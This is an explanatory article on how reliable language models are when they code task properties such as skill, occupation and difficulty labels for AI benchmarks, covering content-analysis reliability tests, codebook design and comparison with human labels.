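# How reliable language models are as coders of task properties in AI evaluation research

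## What it means for a language model to code task properties

AI evaluation is the study of what AI systems can do and where they fail. Researchers usually evaluate a system by scoring its answers on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks. The score shows how often the system succeeded, but not what the tasks required. To find that out, someone has to read and describe each task. Benchmarks often contain thousands of tasks, so researchers increasingly give this work to a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model records features of each task, called task properties, as labels or levels. Recording them is called coding, and the person or model that does it is the coder.

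Suppose a task reads: "These files list a small firm's invoices and bank payments for March. Find every payment that matches no invoice, and write the owner a memo explaining each one." On scales from 0 to 5, a model might code the task as level 2 for quantitative reasoning and level 3 for identifying relevant information. It might also code the occupation as accountant, the skills as getting information and working with computers, and the time a competent person would need as 90 minutes. Quantitative reasoning and identifying relevant information are among the dimensions on which GPT-4o rated benchmark tasks in *Scales++* (2025). The occupation and skills follow O\*NET, a US government database of jobs and work activities.

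### Coding a task and grading an answer

Language models also grade answers, which is a different job from coding tasks. A grader judges whether a system's output, such as a memo, is good enough, whereas a coder labels the task itself, and those labels should be the same even if no system has ever attempted it. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala et al., 2026) used one model, Gemini 3 Pro, for both jobs. The model graded answers to GDPval, a benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations, and separately estimated from task descriptions how many minutes an expert would need. Success at one job is no evidence of success at the other. A wrong grade affects one system's result on one task, while a wrong label affects the analysis of every system that attempted the task.

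Demand levels, such as the "level 2" above, record how much of an ability a task requires. The largest collection discussed here is the ADeLe battery from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which has 16,108 model annotations on each scale. Skill labels record the activities a task involves. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 assign them to tasks from 43 benchmarks. They also had GPT-5 assign occupation labels, which let researchers compare benchmarks with the labour market. Human completion times express a task's size in familiar units. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses Claude's estimates of how long people would need, without AI, for the tasks in 100,000 conversations.

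### Content analysis and its tests of reliability

Social scientists have long turned text into data by having people code it, a method called content analysis. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) quotes the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's definition of the method as "a research technique for making replicable and valid inferences from texts." The researcher begins with a codebook, which *Generative Large Language Models (gLLMs) in Content Analysis* (Kravets-Meinke, Schmid-Petri and colleagues, 2025) describes as a document of defined concepts, categories, coding rules and examples. A rubric is the part of a codebook that defines a single scale. Several coders then label the same texts separately, and the researcher checks how much they agree before treating the labels as data.

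In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff distinguishes three tests by the sources of error each one captures. The last column of the table follows from what each test compares.

| Test | What the researcher compares | Errors that lower the result | Errors that can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | One coder's labels with the same coder's later labels for the same tasks | The coder's own inconsistency | Any misreading that the coder repeats |
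| Reproducibility | Labels from coders who work independently from the same codebook | Inconsistency within coders, and differences in how they read the task or the codebook | Mistakes that all the coders share |
| Accuracy | A coder's labels with a trusted outside standard | All of these, plus systematic bias, meaning error that leans in one direction | Mistakes in the standard |

Accuracy gives the strongest evidence and stability the weakest. But measuring accuracy requires a trusted standard, which rarely exists. Krippendorff points out that where one exists for every text, nobody needs to code the texts again. Content analysts therefore rely mainly on reproducibility (which he calls replicability in this text).

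Some task properties have a clearer standard to check against than others. For the invoice task, a researcher could time several accountants and compare the model's 90 minutes with the results, but nobody can look up a task's true level of quantitative reasoning. Researchers usually compare the model with human labels instead, which many papers call "gold" or "ground truth". "Reference labels" is a safer name. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend building a set of such labels carefully and warn that even a careful set may contain errors. Reference labels can also come from models. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, built a benchmark from the unanimous votes of three models and audited the result. The best cheap models matched those labels 97 to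 99% of the time. That figure measures accuracy only if the reader accepts the vote as a standard; otherwise it measures agreement among models on posts clear enough for three of them to agree.

For reproducibility, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, require coders to work independently of each other from common instructions, on a random or nearly random sample of units. They also want coders "common enough to be found elsewhere", so that another team could repeat the work. Krippendorff also lists practices that raise agreement without making the data more trustworthy: choosing coders who are close acquaintances or have a stake in the result, training them thoroughly without documenting the training, and letting them settle doubtful cases by discussion. With any of these practices, coders may agree for reasons that are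 not in the codebook.

Reliability matters because labels that change with the coder cannot support a conclusion about the tasks. But reliable labels may still be invalid, meaning that they don't capture the property they are named after. A coder who rated "reasoning demand" by the length of the task text would give the same labels every time, and so would anyone else who used that rule, but the labels would measure length. Camuffo and colleagues describe a similar failure in models, which may judge by a surface feature such as fluent or promotional wording instead of the intended criterion when a rubric lacks concrete anchors for its levels.

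Some content analysts dispute that agreement is always a precondition for validity. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, argue that a text can give too little information to settle a label, carry several meanings at once, or fit several categories equally well. Coders might reasonably assign the invoice task to an accountant or to a bookkeeping clerk. A codebook that forces them to choose one would raise agreement by hiding the fact that the task fits both. The argument is persuasive for occupations and skills, where categories overlap, but it does not excuse all poor agreement. Baden and colleagues count a disagreement as valid only if it is replicable, meaning that new coders would split over the same tasks again.

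### Why a label is a measurement

Wang and colleagues used their labels to argue that benchmark builders neglect large parts of the economy. Management was a leading example. They found that 88% of its work is digital, but that it accounts for 1.4% of benchmark examples. Both numbers depend on model coding. Claude Sonnet 3.7 sorted each occupation's duties into digital and physical, and GPT-5 matched the benchmark tasks to fields of work. If GPT-5 tended to file budgeting tasks under computing whenever they came with a spreadsheet, the 1.4% would be too low, and readers couldn't detect the error from the count.

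A label therefore needs the same evidence whether a person or a model assigned it. A claim about neglected occupations, for example, depends on the occupation labels in the same way whether they came from a research assistant or GPT-5. For this reason, Camuffo and colleagues hold model annotation to the same measurement standards as human coding. The researcher's construct and rubric set the criterion, and the model is an instrument for applying it, much as a trained coder applies a codebook. Fang and colleagues also treat language models as useful but imperfect measurement instruments, and they add that labelling errors can distort a later statistical analysis even when overall accuracy looks high.

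Wang and colleagues drew 90 examples at random across the benchmarks and had two people review the model's mappings. They reported agreement of 90.9% for fields of work and 89.3% for skills. This is reasonable support for the broad finding that benchmarks are concentrated in programming. It is much weaker evidence about management, since a sample of 90 would contain only one or two management tasks if their share really is 1.4%.

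### Where a model strains the old assumptions

Content analysts wrote their rules for people, who bring separate histories to the codebook. A language model is a different sort of coder, which Haman defines by a specific model version, a prompt and a sampling configuration. The coder's full configuration also includes the examples in the prompt and the required answer format. Changing any part of it creates a new coder for purposes of reliability.

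Three runs of one model configuration are not equivalent to three coders. The runs share the same training and instructions and differ mainly through the randomness with which the model picks its words, so their agreement shows only that the results are stable. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) gives an unusually clear example. GPT-4.1 read what about 10,000 baseball fans had written about a day at the stadium and predicted the rating, from 0 to 10, that each fan had given it. Across three runs, 87% of the predictions were identical and 99.9% were within one point of each other, but in every run the average prediction was 0.96 points below the fans' own ratings. Hong and colleagues think part of the gap is real, because people write about irritations that they overlook when they give an overall rating. Whatever its cause, the gap would not have been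 revealed by a fourth run or by averaging all the runs.

Different models usually agree with each other less than repeated runs of one model do. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) had eight models from five companies code 13,166 passages from workplace interviews. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Repeated runs of one model, using a codebook it had written, averaged between .76 and .92 depending on the model. Different models applying one shared codebook reached about .69. The two conditions used different codebooks, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the choice of model matters. A researcher who ran only the most stable model would have reported .92 and missed the disagreement between models.

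Some published figures combine agreement between models with the stability of each model across runs. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), a study of argument structure, reports an alpha of .712 over nine judgements per item, three from each of three models. Nine judgements form 36 pairs, and 9 of those pairs compare two runs of the same model, so a quarter of the comparisons measure stability rather than agreement between models. The study also reports the two separately. Each model repeated its own label in 81 to 89% of cases, and all three models agreed on 79% of items.

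Even stability means something different for a model. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), a human expert annotated the same myths three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months, while each model did its ten runs back to back. The study treats these as two kinds of reliability, because the human's repeats test whether a person's reading of the codebook drifts over time and the model's test how much chance affects its output. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, can reduce that chance variation without making the labels more correct. Researchers also can't assume that a model will be stable. When *Rating Roulette* (2025) had models grade answers from a chatbot benchmark three times, alpha ranged from 0.265 to 0.563. Coding may well be steadier than grading, but these figures are a reason to test its stability.

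Using several models avoids counting one coder three times, but it doesn't guarantee independence, because developers train their models on similar data and the models may make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes make the labels look more reliable even though the coders are no more accurate. Suppose two coders each get 10% of yes-or-no labels wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 82% of tasks, and about one in 80 of the agreed labels is wrong. If they mislabel exactly the same tasks, they agree on 100%, and one in ten of the agreed labels is wrong. Krippendorff's warning about thorough but undocumented training applies well here, since outsiders rarely know what data a commercial model learned from.

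When human coders leave, another team can use the codebook and a description of their training to recruit similar people. Researchers have no such assurance with a hosted model, which runs on its developer's computers. Fang and colleagues note that developers may change these models without notice and that older versions may become unavailable to the public. A researcher who returns after a year may find a different model under the same product name, or no model at all, and then cannot repeat even the stability test. Small changes in settings can also affect the results. When Tamme and colleagues reduced the amount of reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro did before answering, on a trial set of 60 passages, its alpha across runs rose from .760 to .815 and some of its labels changed.

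The coder may also belong to the same family as the systems under study. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* describes an Anthropic report in which Claude read transcripts of its own use and coded both how long each task would have taken a person and whether Claude had succeeded. Success on requests sent through Anthropic's programming interface fell from about 60% for tasks under an hour to about 45% for tasks over five hours. Claude coded both properties, so if it rated success more leniently on tasks it had labelled as short, part of the decline would come from the coding.

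One precaution is to avoid having a model code its own answers. In *Same question, different history* (2026), which covers the answers of eleven models, GPT-4o mini coded the answers of the other ten and a Google model coded those of GPT-4o mini. When the coder labels tasks instead of answers, it has no answers of its own to avoid, but it can still share blind spots with the models being tested. A model that misses the catch in a problem may label the problem easy, and another model from the same developer may then fail it for the same reason. The analysis would record a surprising failure on an easy task. Using a coder from a different developer makes this less likely, to the extent that its blind spots differ.

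## Writing a codebook that different coders apply alike

Changing the coder doesn't help when the codebook leaves every coder to decide what a property means. Two people who understand "requires planning" differently will disagree about many tasks. A model may consistently apply yet another reading, and that consistency looks like reliability. Researchers can prevent many of these problems before coding starts by deciding exactly what the coder is labelling and writing down how to settle awkward cases.

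### What one label covers

A label may describe a single question, a task with several parts or a whole benchmark. Content analysts call the thing being labeled the unit of coding. In the invoice task, matching payments takes some arithmetic, but writing the memo takes almost none. A single level for quantitative reasoning could describe the harder part, the average of the two or the part that takes longer, so the codebook has to specify which.

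METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, ran into this problem with software issues from one of its own repositories. One issue described two separate pieces of work, so METR split it. The repository's maintainers needed 235 minutes for one piece and 5 minutes for the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, succeeded at the short piece in all five attempts and scored zero on the long one in all five. If METR had kept the issue whole, it would have recorded a single four-hour task that the model couldn't do.

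People also disagree when one unit contains two things worth labelling. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 linguistics students label the evaluation in whole sentences from TED talks as Affect (feelings), Judgement (assessments of people's behaviour) or Appreciation (assessments of things). One speaker said that biologists get "furious" about a claim because there is "absolutely" no evidence yet of life beyond Earth. One student labelled the anger, and another labelled the remark about evidence. Imamovic and colleagues suggest splitting such sentences into clauses, and a researcher can split a task with several parts in the same way.

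Tasks and attempts at tasks are also different units. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) presents 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts. Its builders tagged each task with the obstacles it contains, for example a "dynamic environment", where new messages arrive while the AI agent is working. The tag doesn't show why an agent failed, because the agent may have gone wrong before any message arrived. The builders therefore labelled attempts separately, recording whether the agent handled the obstacle, failed because of it or never properly faced it.

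### What the coder may see

The codebook should also list the material that the coder reads with each task, because a worked solution can change the labels a great deal. In *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini named the skills needed for 2,470 mathematics and science questions, with and without their worked solutions. Overlap was measured as the number of words that two sets of labels share, divided by the number of different words in the two sets combined. Two runs on the question alone overlapped by 0.73, while runs with and without the solution overlapped by 0.37.

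Both figures are lowered by rewording, where two labels name the same skill in different words. But the 0.73 already includes the rewording that happens when nothing changes, so the further drop is due to the solution. This is probably because a solution shows one route to the answer, and the coder names the skills on that route. For example, a student could solve a geometry problem with coordinates or with similar triangles, but the coder labels it "coordinate geometry" if the solution uses coordinates.

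Neither set of labels was clearly better. Arda and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, compare the two sets for 600 questions without being told which was which. It chose consistently for 357 of them, and those choices split almost evenly between the two sets. It chose the question-only labels for 59% of the mathematics questions and the solution-based labels for 61% of the science questions. A model's choices are weak evidence about which labels are correct, but the even split fits the view that coders who see only the question record the skills a reader would expect to need, while those who see the solution record the skills that one successful answer used. Arda and colleagues kept the question-only version, which also works for benchmarks that have no published solutions.

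For tasks done on a computer, the coder may also see the tools or a recording of someone using them. *OSWORLD 2.0* counts the applications in each task in two ways. Based on the instruction and setup alone, 64.8% of tasks involve at least two applications. The share rises to 75.9% when the count includes applications that AI agents opened during their attempts. Both counts are legitimate, but only the first describes what the task requires.

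The codebook also has to specify whether a label describes the work the task asks for or the work that earns the score. If the scorer of the invoice task checks only the list of unmatched payments, a system can get full marks with a badly written memo. A coder who knows this may give the task a low level for writing, while one who has read only the instruction will give it a higher level.

Some information is best withheld from the coder. Arda and colleagues told GPT-4o mini which benchmark each question came from, and their prompt listed different examples of good labels for each benchmark. They later found that 30 of their 100 skills occurred in only one benchmark. Much of that difference surely comes from the benchmarks themselves, since a test of following instructions differs from a chemistry exam. But a coder who knows the benchmark may also choose labels that seem typical of it, so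 some of the difference may come from the prompt. The coder also shouldn't see which tasks AI systems failed, because that could make those tasks look more demanding.

### Explicit and inferred properties

A coder can point to the evidence for explicit properties, such as whether a task comes with two files or sets a word limit. Other properties have to be inferred. The invoice task doesn't mention tact, for example, but a coder might conclude that a memo about a client's missing payments needs it.

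In the TED study, Imamovic and colleagues told the students to label the overall evaluation in each sentence, but not whether to code what the speaker stated or what the speaker implied. One speaker remarked that people tend to remember "the occasional miss". Both students followed the guidelines, but one read this as implied criticism of a person and chose Judgement, while the other read it as a comment on the miss itself and chose Appreciation. A codebook for tasks likewise needs a rule on whether coders may infer properties or must code only what the task states. If it allows inference, it should require coders to note what in the task supports each inferred property.

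METR's "messiness factors" show how precisely an inferred property can be defined. METR wanted to know whether AI systems do worse on tasks that are messy in the ways real work is. Two contractors and a researcher coded software and research tasks for 16 yes-or-no factors, such as whether the environment changes during the task and whether the task provides no way to check an answer. For the factor on irreversible mistakes, the coder answers yes if a fairly weak worker, at the 20th percentile of people with a background in the field, would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the score they could achieve during the first half of the work. Even with this precise wording, coders must still imagine how that worker would behave, so they may disagree.

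METR added up the factors to give each task a score from 0 to 16. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Each additional point was associated with a success rate roughly 8 percentage points lower than predicted from the task's length. METR's researchers warned against taking this at face value. They had chosen factors they thought would affect AI performance and expected each to make tasks harder, so they had partly tailored the list to the weaknesses of the models of the time. The link between messiness and failure may therefore look stronger than it is, and the score may work less well for much older or newer models. A researcher can reduce this problem by finalizing the list before looking at any results and testing it on systems released later.

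### Difficulty depends on the solver

Difficulty is especially hard to code consistently because it depends on who is doing the task. *OSWORLD 2.0* compared difficulty for people with difficulty for AI agents. For people, it rated a task easy if a skilled user would need less than 30 minutes, medium if they would need up to two hours, and hard if they would need longer. For agents, it used the average score of five models and rated a task easy above 0.7 and hard below 0.3.

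| Difficulty for people | Share of tasks that were hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Easy | 44.4% |
| Medium | 57.4% |
| Hard | 76.3% |

The two kinds of difficulty are related, but only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents. For example, a person can quickly close a pop-up window that moves around the screen, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the window used to be. The exact percentages are uncertain because the result for easy tasks is probably based on only nine tasks. The percentages match a split of 9 easy, 61 medium and 38 hard tasks, which adds up to the benchmark's 108. The comparison also uses time as a measure of difficulty, although a long task can be merely tedious.

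A change to a task can make it harder for people but easier for a model. In a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of reports, METR replaced the file names with meaningless ones and removed the report's name from the question. The time people took rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the report by the exact abbreviation in the question, found nothing and guessed. Without the abbreviation, it searched more widely. This was a single task, but it shows that "harder" doesn't always mean the same thing for people and models.

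"Difficulty for humans" is also too vague, because it doesn't specify which humans. When METR gave several of its software issues to outside contractors, the contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A codebook could instead define difficulty as "minutes needed by an accountant with two years' experience who has never seen this firm's books". For difficulty for AI systems, the codebook would have to name the models and their tools, and the researcher would measure success instead of asking a coder to guess it.

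### Categories, levels and examples

Researchers can record a property as a category, such as present or absent, or as an ordered level, as ADeLe's rubrics do. Levels hold more information, but every boundary between them needs its own rule. If level 3 is "moderate reasoning" and level 4 is "substantial reasoning", coders have to decide for themselves where the boundary is, and they will decide differently. A usable rubric names a feature that level 4 tasks have and level 3 tasks lack. It also gives an example close to the boundary, since an example from the middle of a level helps only with cases that were already clear.

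In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) propose a format that people and models can both read. Each category has a label, a one-sentence definition, clarifications of what belongs and what doesn't, and examples of both with explanations. They applied it to three political science codebooks. One of these, on violence in Pakistan, defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups or a crowd that turns violent. A note puts clashes between a crowd and the police under a different category, "violent political demonstration". Notes like this are especially useful because coders mostly hesitate between neighbouring categories.

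For the same reason, the coder should see all the categories together. Halterman and Keith point out that a drone strike could pass for an assassination if the coder doesn't know that the codebook has a separate category for drone strikes. Likewise, a coder who sees only the definition of "accountant" will probably assign the invoice task to that category without considering whether "bookkeeping clerk" fits better.

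Examples have to agree with the definitions. In the same codebook, one example describes an attack by rivals over a land dispute that killed a man and injured his brother. The codebook classes this as a riot on the grounds that the motive wasn't political. But its definition of a riot requires sizeable groups or a crowd, and the example mentions neither. Coders will disagree on similar cases depending on whether they follow the definition or the example. Codebook writers can catch such conflicts by covering up the answers and coding the examples from the definitions alone.

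Categories also need a suitable breadth. Arda and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to avoid any skill label that would apply to more than 15% of a benchmark. The goal is sensible, but a coder who reads one question at a time can't check how widely a label applies, so the researcher has to check this after a trial run. Arda and colleagues got 13,276 different labels and merged them into 100 groups by similarity. The group named "Quadratic Formula" includes a question about the greatest value of a fraction, which can be answered without the formula. When categories come from automatic grouping, someone has to read each group's contents before naming it.

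### Borderline, missing and multiple labels

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) uses a template for yes-or-no labels with one rule for yes, one for no and one for tricky cases, each at most ten words long. The study needed the template because it repeated the coding of earlier studies, most of which hadn't published their codebooks. Ten words are rarely enough for a subtle property, but a separate rule for tricky cases is worth copying. Without one, each coder decides those cases alone, and the codebook doesn't improve.

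A missing label can mean that the property is absent, that the question doesn't apply or that the coder can't tell, so a codebook needs a separate code for each. Wu (2026), in *Exploring and Testing Skill-Based Behavioral Profile Annotation*, had two people code 14 features of Chinese colour words in 300 lines of text. One feature was valency, which concerns the other elements that a verb requires. In most of the lines the word wasn't acting as a verb, but the codebook had no label for "not applicable", so the coders left those cells empty. Only 6.3% of the lines had an agreed label for valency. Agreement within that small group was high, which would mislead anyone who didn't know how many lines were missing. For AI tasks, "can't tell" matters most when the coder hasn't seen an attached file, because "no" would record the property as absent when the file might show that it's present.

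Many tasks have several properties. *OSWORLD 2.0* lets coders apply as many of its ten obstacle tags as fit, and the average task has 2.7. Coders don't have to pick just one, but the codebook still has to specify how important a property must be to a task for the tag to apply. "The task can't be completed without it" is a much stricter threshold than "the task involves it".

Imamovic and colleagues allowed multiple labels and also offered an "Ambiguous" label for sentences where more than one category seemed to apply but it was unclear which. A coder torn between Affect and Judgement could therefore record both or choose Ambiguous. In a comparison of three models with a senior researcher, no model chose Ambiguous for a sentence that the researcher had also marked Ambiguous. A safer design records each plausible label and has a separate field for doubt.

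Allowing multiple labels per item also makes omissions hard to notice. Arda and colleagues had three people with engineering degrees judge 780 pairs of a question and a skill the model had assigned to it, and the majority accepted 83.6% of the pairs. This is good evidence that most of the assigned skills were relevant, but it can't show which skills the model left out, because the judges saw only the assigned ones.

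### Codebooks that people cannot apply

If people can't apply a codebook consistently, a researcher has little reason to blame a model for failing to do so. In the TED study, the students' average alpha was 0.38 for whether a sentence was evaluative and between 0.19 and 0.23 for the three categories. Agreement was low partly because the coders were not native English speakers and were sometimes tired. But Imamovic and colleagues report that students with excellent English also disagreed, and they attribute part of the problem to gaps in the guidelines.

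The models also had trouble with Judgement, the students' weakest category. They found only 16 to 22% of the sentences that the senior researcher had labelled Judgement, compared with 84 to 90% of those labelled Affect. The models agreed with the senior researcher more than the students did on all three categories, but their highest alpha was only 0.47, and closer agreement with one expert doesn't fix a codebook that other people can't follow.

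Wu's study offers a way to find out which definitions need repair. The two coders worked from the written definitions, without a training session or discussion. They then separately revisited the labels on which they had differed. The table covers four of the 14 features and reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which can be read on the same scale as alpha.

| Feature | Kappa in the first round | Disagreements | Resolved in the second round |
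|---|---|---|---|
| Word class | .889 | 9 | 7 |
| Left collocation (what comes before the word) | .106 | 237 | 163 |
| Lexicalisation degree (how far the phrase has become a fixed word) | .060 | 130 | 0 |
| Construction type | .036 | 239 | 0 |

Left collocation and lexicalisation degree did equally badly in the first round, but only left collocation recovered in the second. Wu concludes that features like left collocation suffered because the coders had to judge 14 things at once, and that features like lexicalisation degree have definitions that don't settle the cases. Coding fewer properties at a time addresses the first problem, while the second requires rewriting the definitions. By Wu's criteria, five features were usable after the first round, four became usable after the second and five remained unusable. Failure in the second round is stronger evidence than success, because coders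 who know that a label is disputed may simply switch to the other likely answer.

Features that were hard for the two people also tended to be hard for GPT-5.4, with a correlation of 0.88 between human and model difficulty across 12 features. This suggests that much of the difficulty came from the definitions. The correlation probably overstates the similarity, though, because Wu compared the model's labels with those on which the two people had agreed, and such labels are less reliable for features where people rarely agree. Evidence collected after the coding is also needed to determine whether a particular wrong label came from the codebook or the model.

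### Whether a model follows the definition

People who code texts usually know that a codebook may use a word in a special sense, but models may apply the ordinary sense instead. Halterman and Keith give the example of "protest". One well-known dataset counts rallies in support of a person or cause as protests, and another excludes them. A model that applies the ordinary sense would give the same labels under both codebooks, and at least one set would be wrong.

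Halterman and Keith tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and found that they had limited ability to follow the codebooks without extra training. Training on examples coded by people improved performance by up to 55%. These were small models from 2024, and today's best are far more capable, so the study shows that the problem exists but not how common it is now. Ordinary accuracy tests can easily miss it, because a model that uses a term's everyday meaning instead of the codebook's definition still gets the right answer whenever both lead to the same label.

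More recently, *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) revised two definitions in the Pakistan codebook, first "other" and then "assassination", and had newer models code the same texts again with each version. Each revision moved Gemma 4 31B's results on the 573 development texts in the predicted direction, so that model's labels do respond to the wording of a definition. But the revised definition of assassination still describes something that most people would call an assassination, so the result can't show which the model would follow if the name and the definition conflicted.

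*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) sets up that conflict by reassigning definitions to different labels, so that a text that fits the definition under one label fits the name of another. It also varies the coded examples separately, because a model may be copying those instead. A researcher can run a small version of this test without human labels by swapping the definitions of "planning" and "calculation". A model that follows the definitions will swap its labels, while one that follows the names will keep them the same. Rewording a prompt while keeping the definition is a different test, in which the labels should not change.

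Until a model has passed such a test, plain or invented label names are safer than familiar ones. A model given a narrow definition of "reasoning" may rely on what it has already learned about reasoning instead, and a name like "D1" reduces that risk.

### Rewriting "requires multi-step reasoning"

Suppose a codebook contains the property "requires multi-step reasoning" and nothing else. The phrase doesn't specify what a step is, whether the steps have to depend on each other or who is doing the reasoning. A codable version might read:

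- Labels: D1 for present, D0 for absent, and "can't tell" if the coder lacks a file that the task refers to.
- Material: the whole task with its attached files, but no solution and no results from AI systems.
- Definition: choose D1 if an adult with ordinary schooling and a calculator, who doesn't already know the answer, must work out one result and then use it to work out another.
- What counts as a result: a fact that the task doesn't state. One arithmetic operation or one comparison gives one result, however large the numbers.
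- What doesn't count: reading, copying, formatting, or repeating an operation on separate items.
- Several routes: choose D0 if any reasonable route avoids the second, dependent result.

Under the old wording, two coders might label a borderline task differently because one takes "multi-step" to mean many operations and the other, operations that build on each other.

| Task | Old wording, read as "many operations" | Old wording, read as "operations that build on each other" | New rule |
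|---|---|---|---|
| Convert twelve invoice totals from dollars to euros at the rate given. | Yes | No | D0, because no conversion uses the result of another |
| An invoice dated 3 March was due in 30 days. The payment arrived on 5 April. Was it late? | No | Yes | D1, because the solver must work out the due date, 2 April, and then compare the payment date with it |

The two coders disagree about both tasks, and the old wording supports either coder's reading. The new rule settles both cases, even when the solver uses a different method. For example, someone who counts the 33 days between the invoice and the payment still has to compare that result with 30.

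The rule improves agreement, but it lets the researcher report only how many tasks contain dependent steps, not how many require reasoning. A proof that depends on a single brilliant idea may count as D0, although most people would say that it demands more reasoning than checking a due date. The rule also makes it easy for a task to count as D1. If the first task asked for the total in euros as well, it would become D1, because the sum depends on the conversions. A researcher who wants finer distinctions could record the length of the longest chain of dependent results, which would replace the category with levels that coders can tell apart by counting.

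Before a model codes thousands of tasks with such a rule, two people who didn't help write it should each apply it to the same few dozen tasks, without consulting each other or its author. Each disagreement points to a line that needs rewriting. The revised rule then needs testing on new tasks, because its author has adjusted it to fit the old ones.

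## Collecting human labels for comparison

Once people can apply the codebook, the researcher needs human labels to compare with the model's. Papers often reduce the comparison to one figure, such as "93% agreement with human annotators". That figure depends on the model, but also on who the annotators were, which tasks they coded and whether they saw the model's label before giving their own.

### Approving a label and producing one

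Besides the 90-task review mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues asked three graduate students from their own institution to grade GPT-5's labels for 20 tasks from each benchmark. The students saw each task with the fields of work and skills GPT-5 had chosen, and judged whether these captured the task's core intent. They gave one of four verdicts: all correct, all wrong, some missing or some extra. GPT-5's labels matched the students' judgement 92% of the time for fields of work and 93% for skills.

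Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, hid the model's labels from the human coders. The study covers 177,436 software tools that AI agents can call, such as a tool for sending email. Developers publish these tools on "servers", programs that bundle related tools under a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned every tool to one of 12 broad areas of work derived from O\*NET. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning then chose among the same 12 areas. Eight coded 100 tools each, and six coded 100 servers each. They agreed with Claude on 74% of tools and 78% of servers.

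Stein also reports agreement among the human coders using Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure for more than two coders. Kappa was 0.57 for tools and 0.32 for servers, whereas the percentages compare people with Claude. Kappa can be low even when coders often match, because it discounts matches expected by chance. Such matches are common when most items belong to one category, and 67% of these tools are for software and IT. Still, a kappa of 0.32 means that the people were divided about servers, so a mismatch with Claude is weak evidence that Claude was wrong.

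Approving a label is easier than producing the same one independently, because more than one label can be defensible. Wang and colleagues give the example of a task to build a music recommendation system, which could belong to media or to computing. A grader shown either label could accept it, but a blind coder might choose the other one.

Suppose that 60% of tasks fit one category and 40% fit two categories equally well. The model and a blind coder each choose only suitable categories, picking at random when there are two. Graders would approve 100% of the model's labels, but the blind coder would match only 80% of them, even though neither made a mistake. The more useful figure depends on the claim. To report that 1.4% of benchmark tasks belong to management, a researcher needs coders who would put the same tasks there, so blind agreement matters. For the claim that a task plausibly involves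 a skill, approval is closer to what the researcher needs.

Wang and colleagues' 92% and Stein's 74% come from studies that differed in material as well as blinding, so blinding alone can't explain the gap. Benchmark tasks state a goal, while a tool for editing files could serve almost any occupation. Anthropic's *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) is a closer comparison for Stein's study, which used the same 12 areas of work. Claude assigned conversations to those areas and then to narrower categories, and people judged whether 150 of the assignments were acceptable.

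| Study | Material | Did people see the model's label? | Result for the broadest categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Benchmark tasks | Yes | 92% for fields of work, 93% for skills |
| *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* | Conversations with Claude | Yes | 95.3% acceptable |
| Stein | Tools and servers | No | 74% for tools, 78% for servers |

At the narrowest level, where Claude chose among 19,530 O\*NET tasks, people still found 86% of the assignments acceptable. Stein considered labels below the broadest level too unreliable to use, partly because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on fewer than 70% of them. With thousands of overlapping categories, many answers can be acceptable.

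*RITE* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of seeing the label, because the same six people judged the same items before and after seeing it. They graded 100 recorded attempts by AI agents at e-commerce tasks, rather than coding task properties. They first judged blind whether each attempt had solved the task. The interface then locked their answers, showed them an automatic judge's verdict with its reasons, and asked whether they agreed. The blind majority of three people matched the judge on 76% of attempts, but 84% of individual responses agreed with its verdict once it was shown. For a different label, whether the agent had noticed a problem in its data, the figures were 87% and 89%. The comparison is imperfect because it compares majorities with individual responses. People who have just committed to an answer may also be harder to sway than people who see the model's label first.

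A labeler who changes a grade after seeing the model's isn't always deferring to the model. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a physician graded ten facts from medical consultations that a model had classed as critical. The physician agreed with the model on one of the ten when grading blind, and on six after seeing the model's grades and reconsidering. About half of the change came from context the physician had not weighed in a quick first pass. The other half may be deference, but the agreement count alone doesn't show how much of the change came from each.

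### How a suggestion shifts the label

Psychologists call the pull of a first suggestion anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured it in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, five people labelled each of 200 quotations from conversations in New York about COVID-19, using a codebook with 20 labels. Some saw GPT-4's suggested labels, and others saw none. A label counted if at least three of the five people chose it.

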